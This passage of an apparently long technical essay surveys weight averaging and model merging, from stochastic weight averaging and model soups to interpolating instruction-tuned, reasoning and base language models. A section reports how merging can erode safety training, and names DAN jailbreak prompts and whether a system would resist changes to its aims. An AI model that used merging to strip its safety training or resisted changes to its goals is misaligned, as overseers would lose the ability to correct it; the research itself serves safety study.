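Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) does not use the average during training, so it adds almost no computation. With the same total number of epochs as ordinary training, SWA raised VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.55% to 73.91% and that of a 164-layer residual network from 78.49% to 79.77%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were about 0.3 points. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA raised a pre-trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97%, but the original network did not get those ten extra epochs of training, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

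In a more extreme experiment, Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs without reducing the learning rate. Its checkpoints stayed at about 65% accuracy because the large steps kept overshooting the best weights, but the average of the checkpoints from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%.

They explain this by picturing the checkpoints as points around the rim of a bowl. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the bottom of the bowl, and n checkpoints lie at distance r from it in independent directions. Their average is then about r/√n from the bottom, so its loss is about 1/n of theirs. Real checkpoints from one run are not independent and real losses are not perfect bowls, so the actual gain is smaller. But the picture still explains how mediocre networks can have an excellent average, provided they all lie around the same low point.

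SWA also behaves much like an output average. Izmailov and colleagues saved a series of nearby checkpoints from a 164-layer residual network, then compared averaging their weights with averaging their outputs. The two averages gave the same label to 95.26% of the test images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.33%. The near-linearity bound would lead us to expect this for networks so close together.

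### Model soups

A wider family of relatives comes from fine-tuning one pre-trained model many times. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the alterations to the training images and other settings, and then averaged the results. A "uniform soup" is the plain average of all the fine-tuned networks. A "greedy soup" is more selective:

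1. Sort the networks by accuracy on a set of held-out images.
2. Start with the most accurate one.
3. Add the next network to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

In the main experiment of "Model soups", Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of CLIP (a model pre-trained on images and captions) on ImageNet 72 separate times. They also tested the resulting models on five "shifted" datasets, which contain sketches, unusual photographs and other images unlike those in the training data.

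| System | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single network | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Output average of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup is better evidence about convexity than the greedy soup, although the greedy soup is more accurate on ImageNet. A greedy soup cannot do worse than the best single network on the held-out images, because the procedure leaves out any network that would lower its accuracy there. Its result therefore shows only that some good mixture exists. The uniform soup averages all 72 networks, including the bad ones. On ImageNet it beat all of them except the best, which was 0.41 points ahead, and on the shifted sets it did better than any other system in the table. However, it is only one point in the middle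 of the region.

Wortsman and colleagues also made a greedy soup from fine-tuned copies of ViT-G, a much larger image model. The soup reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.78% for the best single copy. The difference is about 80 of the 50,000 test images.

Averaging two fine-tuned copies, θ₁ and θ₂, of a pre-trained model θ₀ tended to help more when the directions θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀ were closer to perpendicular. Averaging helps little when both copies have moved in the same direction. On the plane through all three networks, the most accurate point often lay between the two fine-tuned copies.

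### What a shared start leaves in common

Two doctoral theses from 2026 offer explanations for these results. Crisostomi interprets the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights as an approximate gradient. In the simplest case, this makes the average easy to calculate. Suppose two copies of θ₀ each take one gradient step of size η, the first to reduce a loss L₁ and the second to reduce a loss L₂. They arrive at θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L₁(θ₀) and θ₂ = θ₀ − η∇L₂(θ₀), so

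λθ₁ + (1−λ)θ₂ = θ₀ − η∇[λL₁ + (1−λ)L₂](θ₀).

The right-hand side is the network that one step on the mixed loss would have produced, so averaging the copies after one step is exactly equivalent to training a single network on both tasks at once. After more steps, each copy computes its gradients at a different point and the equality becomes approximate. Crisostomi therefore stresses the first epoch of fine-tuning, and he treats a network's performance on its task and its ability to merge with others as separate properties.

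In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis reprints the work on convex regions and then looks for the cause of these regions in the individual weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a column times a row, and a few large pieces often account for most of the matrix's effect. The columns and rows of the largest pieces are the matrix's top singular vectors. Yunis found that these vectors stabilize early in training, and that two branches whose average performs well share a small number of them.

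He also ran a control in which two networks had different early training but, from the same step onward, saw the same data in the same order. These networks had a barrier between them and did not share their top singular vectors. So the common ancestor made averaging possible, and similar later training could not replace it. However, the link between shared singular vectors and the missing barrier is a correlation, and something else that the branches inherit could cause both.

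### Text classifiers that fall into separate groups

Averaging networks with a common ancestor does not always work. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. The copies for each task differed only in a random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a new final layer. Some pairs still had large loss barriers between them.

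One of the tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it uses the same main words. A classifier that only checks for shared words can do well on ordinary examples and fail on pairs like the second. Juneja and colleagues used a test set of such pairs to identify the five copies that relied most on this shortcut and the five that relied least on it.

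Within each of these groups, the copies were linearly connected. Between networks from different groups, the loss on ordinary examples rose along the straight line, although both networks did well on those examples. The researchers found similar clusters in two other tasks, recognising duplicate questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. In the duplicate-question task, the clusters differed in how they handled changes in word order.

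Each copy of BERT in these experiments began with a different random final layer, so the copies did not share all their starting weights. Both this difference and the order of the data may contribute to the barriers, and the experiments do not separate their effects. The final layer is tiny compared with the rest of BERT, but it determines the gradients that reach all the other layers during the first steps.

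Even inside a group, connected pairs did not guarantee a convex region. When Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three networks of the same group, it was somewhat higher in the middle of the triangle. This is the opposite of what Yunis and colleagues found for image classifiers, where the middle was better than the corners. To describe such regions, they define an ε-convex basin as a convex set of parameter lists in which any weighted average satisfies

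L(Σ α_i·w_i) ≤ ε + Σ α_i·L(w_i),

where the weights α_i are non-negative and add up to 1. Here ε is an allowance for extra loss, unlike in the ε-convex sets of Petersen and colleagues, where it limits the distance between functions.

They also replace the loss barrier with a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.40. The ordinary barrier is 0, since the loss never exceeds 0.40. But the loss rises by 0.20 between the two points where it is 0.10, so the convexity gap is at least 0.20. If a good network is one with a loss of at most 0.20, averaging the two good networks at those points produces one that isn't good.

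These results are awkward for anyone who wants mixtures to preserve goals or other properties of a system. The two groups performed about equally well in ordinary conditions but would behave differently in unusual ones, and that difference coincided with a barrier between them. This makes it risky to assume that all fine-tuned copies of a model lie in one region. The results are still consistent with the success of model soups, since a greedy soup can leave out members of the other group.

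### Learning rates, long runs and conflicting data

High learning rates can also separate copies of one model. Wortsman and colleagues compared weight averages with output averages of the same pairs of networks. When both networks were trained at a low learning rate, the two averages were about equally accurate, but below their best. Both did well at moderate rates. At high rates the weight average was less accurate than the output average, and the researchers suggest that the networks may have left their common basin. Larger steps also move the copies farther apart, where the near-linearity bound is weaker.

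Evidence on long training runs is mixed. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a full-length run after the split did not raise the barrier. In the duplicate-question task, Juneja and colleagues found that more fine-tuning did not bring the groups of BERT copies together. Copies near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger group, but those near the middle of either group became more firmly part of it. More training seems to deepen an existing separation, but it may not create one by itself.

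Networks trained on different data can still be averaged successfully. Frankle and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter in which two small networks with the same random start learned from non-overlapping subsets of MNIST and remained linearly connected. But both subsets taught the same task. If the data conflict, the one-step formula predicts a different kind of failure. Suppose the base model is undecided about a question, and one copy learns to answer yes while the other learns to answer no. Their gradients are equal and opposite, so the half-and-half average is exactly θ₀, the undecided base model. There is no barrier between the copies, and the average works as well as the base model did, but it has neither of the answers the copies learned.

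### Siblings and ancestors

Most of the networks in these experiments are siblings, which split from one ancestor and then trained for a similar time on the same task. The versions of a self-modifying system would also include the ancestors. SWA successfully mixes earlier and later states of one run, but only from the late part of training, when the network is circling a single low point in the loss. Mixing can fail over longer spans of training. Yunis and colleagues cite earlier work in which the training loss rose sharply on the straight line between an early state of a network and its final state. Two siblings can therefore mix well with each other even if neither mixes well with their shared ancestor.

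Copies of a ResNet-20 that split at step 2,000 of training end up in the same region. Copies that split at step 0 generally end up in different regions, although if one of them were trained further and then copied, its later copies could share a region. Each region may be close to convex, but the set of all these regions is not, because mixtures of networks from different regions fail. The experiments therefore support convexity among descendants of one sufficiently trained network, as long as training continues in much the same way. They give no reason to expect convexity among all the versions a system could reach through changes to its data, objective or training method.

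## Language models made by averaging, and what the average keeps

Language model developers now routinely average weights when producing a model, almost always those of closely related models. Some average successive checkpoints from pretraining, the initial stage, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Others average specialized models fine-tuned from the same model, or copies trained on different rewards. Their technical reports show how these mixtures perform at full scale, but mostly on benchmarks. Controlled experiments on released models provide the evidence about whether a mixture keeps its parent models' habits or safety training.

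### Averages in working models

The base version of the language model A.X K2 is a weight average of six checkpoints. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the checkpoints came from the very end of pretraining, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and later ones counted for more. A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and its developers found that averaging the router's weights helped too. They report that the average was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints. The checkpoints span only about 8 billion tokens, so they lie close together, which is the easiest case for averaging according to the near-linearity bound.

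Giving later checkpoints more weight does not always improve the average. *Extra-Merge* (2026) compared several weightings during the training of GPT-2 Small. Equal weights gave a lower and steadier loss on held-out text than two schemes that favoured recent checkpoints.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The developers tried 22 averages of late checkpoints, some with equal weights and some with weights that favoured the latest. None was better on every measure than the single checkpoint they had already chosen. Averaging raised the German score from 80.10 to 80.34 but lowered the English score from 77.39 to 77.28, so they kept the single checkpoint. Averaging gave no clear improvement, but the result still favours convexity, which only requires a mixture to be about as good as its parents.

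Cohere built its model Command A by merging specialist models for code, mathematics, many languages and other areas. According to *Command A* (2025), the developers averaged the specialists linearly, chose the weights by manual search, and had trouble predicting how much performance a merge would lose in other domains.

They also used averaging to build individual specialists. For the code specialist, they repeated supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with different random seeds and averaged the best two or three runs. The average was always a better starting point for further training. For the multilingual specialist, averaging over seeds helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. At the end, they merged the code specialist produced by reinforcement learning with the checkpoint it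 started from.

A formula in *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and Thai, shows what such an average does to each specialist. If specialist i has weights W_i = W_base + ΔW_i, and the shares λ_i add up to 1, then

Σ λ_i·W_i = W_base + Σ λ_i·ΔW_i.

Averaging keeps the shared base unchanged but shrinks each specialist's update. With five specialists in equal shares, each update shrinks to a fifth of its size, unless the others' updates point in the same direction.

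An average of specialist models can perform substantially worse than a model trained on all the skills together. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned five specialists and compared their linear average with Tulu-3 SFT, a released model trained on all five skills. Each specialist matched or beat Tulu-3 in its own area, except the coding specialist. The averaged model scored 0.551 over the five areas, compared with 0.605 for Tulu-3. It was behind in three areas, level in one and slightly ahead in one. The researchers attribute the gap to interference between the specialists' updates.

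Some developers merge copies of a model trained on different rewards. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model made from three such copies, one for following instructions, one for calling functions in other software, and one for general use. All three started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The developers merged the first two, then merged the result with the general copy using a coefficient of 0.8. They chose their coefficients by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best.

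That merge used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the parameter lists A and B, the mixture is

[sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω]·A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·B.

SLERP's two coefficients add up to more than 1 between the endpoints, so the result is not a convex combination. For closely related models the difference is tiny. If the angle Ω between the two weight vectors has a cosine of 0.99, the SLERP midpoint is the ordinary average multiplied by 1.0025. SLERP results for such pairs are therefore reasonable evidence about weight averages.

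### Why success in these reports proves little

The report on the German and English model is unusual because developers rarely publish failed averages. Developers also tune the coefficients and report the best result. As with greedy model soups, the best result shows only that some good mixture exists.

Tuning also makes the best mixture look better than it is. Suppose 22 averages are exactly as good as a single checkpoint, but noise in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If the noise is independent, the best of the 22 can be expected to look about 0.29 points better by luck, which is more than the German gain of 0.24 points. Averages that share checkpoints have correlated errors, so the effect of luck would be smaller, but a gain of this size is still little evidence of a real improvement.

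The averaged models also nearly always share a base model. *ThinkSwitch* (2026), which uses averaging to keep a fast version and a reasoning version of one model synchronized, calls its assumption "local" because both versions come from the same family. Developers can't learn from such averages how an average of unrelated models would behave.

### Between a direct and a reasoning version

Many developers release one version of a model that answers directly and another that first writes out a long passage of reasoning. It is easy to count how often a model reasons first, so these pairs are a good test of what averaging two models does to a behaviour.

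In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) averaged the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They also averaged Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. They tested the mixtures on five sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to two years of a hard American competition (AIME). In the table, an answer counts as "thinking" if it contains the marker that opens a passage of reasoning.

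| λ (share of reasoning version) | 4B pair: accuracy (%) | 4B pair: answers with thinking (%) | 7B pair: accuracy (%) | 7B pair: answers with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 0 | 34.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 64 | 57.6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 100 | 66.2 | 79 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 100 | 67.3 | 100 |

Accuracy rises fairly steadily with λ, while thinking is absent at 0.3 and, in the 4B pair, present in every response at 0.7. A smooth change in the weights can produce this pattern. Suppose the logit for opening with the marker, relative to the alternative, rises evenly from −10 at λ = 0 to +10 at λ = 1. The probability of thinking is then about 2% at λ = 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.7, so most of the change in behaviour happens between 0.3 and 0.7.

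Inside that band, the mixture thinks more often on school problems than on competition problems, where thinking would help more. Neither parent does this. At λ = 0.5, the 4B mixture thinks in 83% of its answers to the school problems but in only about half of its answers to the competition problems. For the 7B mixture, the figures are 71% and zero.

On AIME 2024, the 7B midpoint combines the weaknesses of its parents. It writes 15,330 tokens per answer, almost as many as the reasoning parent's 17,887, but solves only 20% of the problems, the same share the direct parent solves with 1,470 tokens. The average score over all five sets does not show this failure.

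Yang and colleagues then choose λ separately for each question. The more accurate of their two methods reached 91.6% on the 4B pair, compared with 88.2% for the Thinking version, and used 29% fewer tokens. Many points on the line are therefore useful, though how useful each one is varies by problem.

### A closer look at the switch

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, studied the same 4B pair and a 30B pair from the same family. They took steps of 0.01 between λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7, where both accuracy and answer length rose fastest, and repeated each test 20 times. Steps of 0.1 would show little more than a jump across this range. For the 30B pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, a still harder competition, it began only around 0.69.

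The mixtures did not collapse at any point on the line. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed largely stable. Creative writing scores fell at some values of λ, mainly because the mixtures combined the formats of the two parent models, and some outputs contained stray reasoning markers. A model with mixed formats runs and scores well, but it could break software that expects one format or the other.

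Lan and colleagues had expected worse results, because the parents are unusually far apart. The distance between the 4B versions is 7.9% of the length of the Instruct version's parameter vector, and for the 30B pair it is 3.8%. It was about 0.6% in two earlier successful merges of other models. Yang and colleagues treat the same 4B pair as close, because the cosine similarity between the two versions exceeds 0.99 in every layer. The two descriptions are consistent, because two vectors of equal length, separated by 7.9% of that length, have a cosine similarity of about 0.997. A similarity above 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that two models will merge successfully.

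A test with random changes shows that the region of working models does not extend in every direction. Lan and colleagues deleted a random half of the differences between two versions and doubled the rest. Each weight was then off from its value in the intended version by exactly the size of the original difference, so the result was as far from that version as the other parent is, but in a random direction. These models lost nearly all their ability to use language. But three arbitrary recipes that kept every weight at or between the two parents' values all gave working models. One of them took the Instruct version and replaced the weights that differed most between the parents with the Thinking version's values.

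Lan and colleagues suggest that averaging the two models approximates training the direct model to become the reasoning model and stopping partway. This would explain why the mixtures work and why harder problems need a larger λ. They concede that the idea has no rigorous mathematical basis and that the models were not actually trained this way.

*OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, includes another average of the 4B pair. At λ = 0.6, the average scored 20.0%, compared with 22.0% for Thinking and 13.5% for Instruct. This is slightly higher than the 18.6% given by a straight line between the parents' scores.

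### The argument that the intermediate models are valid

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that every mixture of the two versions is valid. They call a mixture valid if its loss is at most slightly above the higher of the two versions' losses.

1. Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model stay in the same basin of the loss landscape. They cite this as a theorem from a 2020 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues.
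2. A basin is a connected region of low loss.
3. The straight line between two points in the basin stays inside it, assuming that the basin is "approximately convex" nearby.
4. The Instruct and Thinking versions come from one pre-trained model, so no mixture of them has a much higher loss than the worse parent.

Step 3 of the proof assumes convexity instead of proving it. A connected region need not be convex, as the hyperbola of perfect settings showed. Juneja and colleagues also found large barriers between some fine-tuned copies of BERT, which conflicts with the claim that models fine-tuned from the same base are always linearly connected. For these Qwen models, the measurements support the conclusion much better than the proof does.

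The conclusion is also weaker than a low loss barrier as defined earlier, because it compares the mixture with the worse parent. If the parents have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, a mixture with 90% weight on the better parent could have a loss of 0.6 and still count as valid, although the weighted average of the parents' losses is 0.24.

A further theorem in the paper gives two conditions under which accuracy never falls as λ rises. First, the reasoning version must be at least as likely as the direct one to answer each question correctly. Second, the mixture's chance of success may differ from a straight line between its parents', but the rate at which this difference changes with λ must stay below the average gap between the parents. The tabulated results for the 4B pair violate the second condition. The mixture is 2.0 points above the straight line at λ = 0.5 and 4.6 points above it at λ = 0.7,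 so the difference grows at about 13 points per unit of λ, which exceeds the 9.8-point gap between the parents. Measured accuracy also falls from 89.9% at λ = 0.7 to 88.2% at λ = 1, which could not happen if the theorem's conditions held.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a network's internal values change continuously along the line. If λ changes by a small amount, the final layer's values change by at most C times that amount. To calculate C, they take the effect of each layer's change in weights, multiply it by the most that all later layers can amplify it, and add up the results. With 36 layers that can each double a difference, the first layer's contribution is multiplied by 2^35, or about 34 billion. A bound this large allows almost any speed of change. In practice, they found a smooth path, as the main direction of variation in the values at the thinking marker had a correlation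 of 0.974 with λ. Over the same line, the share of answers with thinking went from 0% to 100%, so smooth internal values do not guarantee a gradual change in behaviour.

### Safety training

Hammoud and colleagues studied in 2024 how averaging affects safety training. *AlignMerge* (2025) summarises their work as showing that several common merging recipes, including simple interpolation, can produce highly misaligned models even when each parent is safe on its own. It presents this as a description of earlier work, not as a new measurement.

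In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested mixtures along the whole line between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and its instruction-tuned version, which also has safety training. The sibling experiments left open this case, where one model is descended from the other. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a minimum length, and MATH consists of hard competition problems. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, measured on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. ToxiGen is a safety test based on machine-written hate speech, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer.

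| λ (share of instruction-tuned version) | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | Calibration error | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 0.024 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 0.173 | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 0.265 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 0.352 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.8 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 0.395 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 0.430 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 0.533 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

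At λ = 0.9, the mixture keeps about 98% of what instruction tuning added on IFEval and MATH, but only 35% on ToxiGen. Anyone who checked only IFEval and MATH would conclude that the mixture was almost identical to the instruction-tuned model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score was 60.3 for the base model, 58.1 at λ = 0.9 and 82.8 for the instruction-tuned model, so giving the base model a tenth of the weight removed the whole gain.

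The properties in the table change at different rates. Calibration error rises almost in proportion to λ, and at the midpoint it is within 0.02 of the average of the parents' values. MATH scores rise quickly at first and then level off. The ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 until after the midpoint, and about two thirds of its total rise comes in the last tenth of the line. That value looks like the floor of the test, so the underlying behaviour may have changed more gradually than the score.

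The benchmark and calibration scores come from SLERP merges. Hu and colleagues found similar trade-offs between accuracy and calibration with linear averages, but they do not name the merging method where they report the safety scores. ToxiGen doesn't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so these results cannot show at what λ refusals disappear.

Hu and colleagues ran the sweep to repair the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, and many mixtures did that well. At λ = 0.4, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the tuned one, and calibration error was less than half the tuned model's. But the mixtures near the middle of the line that did well on accuracy and calibration also had the base model's ToxiGen score.

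Hu and colleagues call the base model a "safety floor", arguing that a mixture of a base model and its tuned version must be at least as safe as the base. Their figures do not fully support this. All nine Qwen mixtures scored 1.0 to 2.5 points lower on ToxiGen than the base model, and all nine Gemma mixtures scored at least 0.8 points higher on hazardous knowledge than both the base and the tuned model. These differences are small and may be partly noise, but averaging two models does not guarantee that the mixture's score will fall between theirs.

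*SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that a small share of a safe model can be enough to repair a model that lost some of its safety training when someone fine-tuned it for another task. The method compares each layer's update with that of a safety-trained model and merges only the layers that deviate too far. On Llama-2 and Qwen-2, giving the safe model 10% to 40% of the weight in those layers produced the best trade-offs between performance on school mathematics and resistance to harmful requests.

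This seems to contradict the Gemma sweep, in which a 90% share of the safe model was not enough. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. SafeMERGE starts from models that had safety training before they were fine-tuned and may still retain much of it, whereas a base model never had any. It also averages only selected layers and uses a different safety test. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), also cites work by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which merging reversed the damage that fine-tuning had done to safety training. We therefore can't assume that a coefficient that preserves safety for one pair of models will do so for another.

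Two mixtures of the same models can also differ a good deal in safety, depending on how they are merged. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) scores merged specialists from 0 to 1 on the average of four safety tests. Its figures imply that plain linear averages scored about 0.42 for specialists based on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.74 for Gemma-2-2B-it. The paper's own method raised the Gemma score to 0.89 using the same parents. These scores don't measure how much averaging reduced safety, which would require the parents' scores.

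A merging method can also improve a model's score on one safety test while lowering it on another. For the Llama-3.2-3B specialists, the paper's method improved the linear average's score by 0.06 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it by 0.03 on DAN, a set of prompts designed to talk a model out of its safety rules.

### Benchmark loss and kept properties

Testing whether the set of models with a given property is convex requires two parents that both have the property. The base model in the Gemma sweep was never safe, so the loss of safety there does not by itself refute convexity.

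The same sweeps provide such a test, given suitable thresholds. Suppose a Qwen model counts as safe if it scores at least 60 on ToxiGen. The base model (60.3) and the tuned model (82.8) both qualify, but none of the nine mixtures does; the best scores 59.3. Similarly, if a Gemma model must score at most 57 on WMDP, both parents pass, at 56.2 and 56.4, but all nine mixtures fail, with scores from 57.2 to 58.8. These are weak counterexamples, because the margins are narrow and the thresholds were chosen after seeing the scores. Stronger evidence would come from mixing two parents with thorough but different kinds of safety training, then testing the mixtures at many values of λ on requests that both parents refuse.

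Low loss on a general benchmark cannot replace that test. Suppose one prompt in a hundred calls for a refusal, and both parents handle every prompt correctly. A mixture that has lost the ability to refuse but handles every other prompt correctly has an error rate of 1%, so the parents would still count as linearly connected under the 2% threshold that Frankle and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues' validity argument has the same limit, because it bounds only the measured loss. One could measure loss on refusal prompts alone, but the evidence for a shared basin would then have to come from that loss too.

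Goals are harder to test than refusals, and none of these experiments measures what a system would pursue over a long task or whether it would resist a change to its aims. Thinking before answering, the simplest habit measured here, leaves a visible marker in the text, yet even this habit changed in a way that the benchmark averages did not reveal. A goal has no such marker, so researchers would have to infer it from behaviour across many situations. They would also need to test closely spaced values of λ, including some very near the parents, because the largest change in the Gemma safety score occurred between 0.9 and 1.

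## Mixing outputs or behaviours instead of weights

No general theorem protects a weight average, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For an output average there is one, and it needs only a loss that is convex in the output. Suppose A and B output a and b on an example whose correct answer is y. Then

ℓ(λa + (1−λ)b, y) ≤ λ·ℓ(a, y) + (1−λ)·ℓ(b, y),

because this inequality is the definition of a convex loss ℓ. Averaging both sides over all the examples shows that the output average never has a higher loss than the weighted average of the two networks' losses. So the mixture meets any limit on loss that both parents meet, as it did for infinitely wide networks, but here the parents can have any size, training or architecture.

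For squared error the gain is exactly λ(1−λ)(a−b)², so it grows as the two networks disagree more. In the one-neuron example the gain is ¼·2² = 1, which is why the output average had a loss of 1 and its parents had a loss of 2.

*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) extends the argument to larger groups. With a convex loss, adding one more network to an equal-weight average never raises the expected loss if the networks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Near copies can violate this condition. If two networks have independent errors with variance 1, their average has error variance ½. Adding a copy of the first network gives that network two-thirds of the weight and raises the variance to 5/9.

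Accuracy has no such guarantee, because the error rate is not a convex loss. Suppose there are two possible labels, and network A assigns the correct one a probability of 60% on one image and 10% on another, while B does the reverse. Each network gets one image right, but their average assigns the correct label 35% on both and gets both wrong. Its cross-entropy is still lower, at 1.05 compared with 1.41 for each network. Mattei and Garreau found a milder version of this with a classifier of skin lesions. As they averaged more predictions, cross-entropy fell steadily, but accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong.

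### Getting back to one network

Averaging the outputs of two networks requires running both on every input. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that running the models in parallel on separate devices saves little time when generating text, because the devices must exchange results for every token. Repeated mixing also increases the number of networks, much as repeating the width-doubling construction increases the number of neurons.

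Distillation can shrink an ensemble back to the size of one model by training a single network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the ensemble, the teacher. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used a teacher that averaged the outputs of eight language models with 300 million parameters each. The student, a new 300-million-parameter model, was trained from scratch on the original data plus text sampled from the ensemble. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the student 3.36 and the best single model trained in the ordinary way 3.57, so the student kept 83% of the improvement. Some of the student's improvement may have little to do with mixing, since a student of one 300-million-parameter model also beat its teacher.

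According to *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026), a student model distilled from an ensemble needs only one pass per input when it runs, but tuning the ensemble and then training the student takes about twice as much optimisation as merging the experts directly.

Distillation also has some theoretical support. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) analyses a majority vote among generators that write out their reasoning. A single generator from the same class can be trained on the ensemble's reasoning. With enough unlabelled prompts, its error bound shrinks at the same rate as the ensemble's as the number of demonstrations grows. The bound covers only errors, so the single generator may differ from the ensemble in other respects.

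A distilled student can differ a lot from the average of its teachers. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) tested entity tracking in small distilled students and in ensembles that average the teachers' outputs directly. With the smaller of two training budgets, one student scored 37.10 and the ensemble of its two teachers scored 25.15. With the larger budget the order reversed, and the students scored about 22 while the ensembles scored 23.85 and 27.02. A distilled network is therefore a new system that at best approximates the mixture. Some error is usually unavoidable, because a network of fixed size often cannot compute the average of two others exactly.

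### Two drivers and an obstacle

The convex-loss inequality applies to one output at a time. When a system acts repeatedly, it matters whether the mixture picks one of its parent systems at the start and keeps it, or picks again at every step.

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. One driver always steers 10° left around it, and the other always steers 10° right. Both pass safely, but the equal average of their steering angles is 0°, which hits the obstacle. The inequality still holds, because the average has a smaller squared error than either driver when scored against an even mix of left and right turns, but squared error is the wrong loss here.

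Now suppose that passing the obstacle takes ten consecutive steps in the same direction. A system that tosses a fair coin at each step succeeds only if all ten tosses agree, which has probability 2·(½)¹⁰ = 2/1024, or about 0.2%. A behaviour mixture tosses one coin at the start and always succeeds. If the coin instead picks the left driver with probability λ, the system that tosses at each step succeeds with probability λ¹⁰ + (1−λ)¹⁰, which is only about 35% even at λ = 0.9.

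This failure occurs in real robots. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle after seeing 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. A policy trained by regression on the demonstrated actions pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes how a policy that samples each action separately can switch between routes from one action to the next, because nothing commits it to one route.

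Their own policy computes the passages between nearby obstacles, picks one using the goal and its previous choice, and steers through it. In simulation it succeeded in 96.5% of test cases in familiar settings and 95.2% in new ones, compared with at most 43% and 20% for four standard learning methods. A simple rule that used the same passages but had no memory reached 79.2% and 66.7%. That rule also had no learned way to tell which passage leads to the goal, so the comparison does not show how much memory alone helps.

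It is less clear how often such conflicts arise. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found few of them in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive.

When generating text, choosing a model at random for each token is equivalent to averaging the models' probabilities. If a system picks model i with probability λ_i and samples the next token from it, the chance of token x is Σ λ_i·P_i(x), which is also its probability in the weighted average. Fu and colleagues used this to run only one model per token, which made generation 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than ordinary ensembling. The equivalence fails if the system always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. Because an ensemble with fixed weights behaves as if it chose a model afresh for each token, it can begin an argument in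 one model's manner and continue it in another's.

### One choice, reproduced step by step

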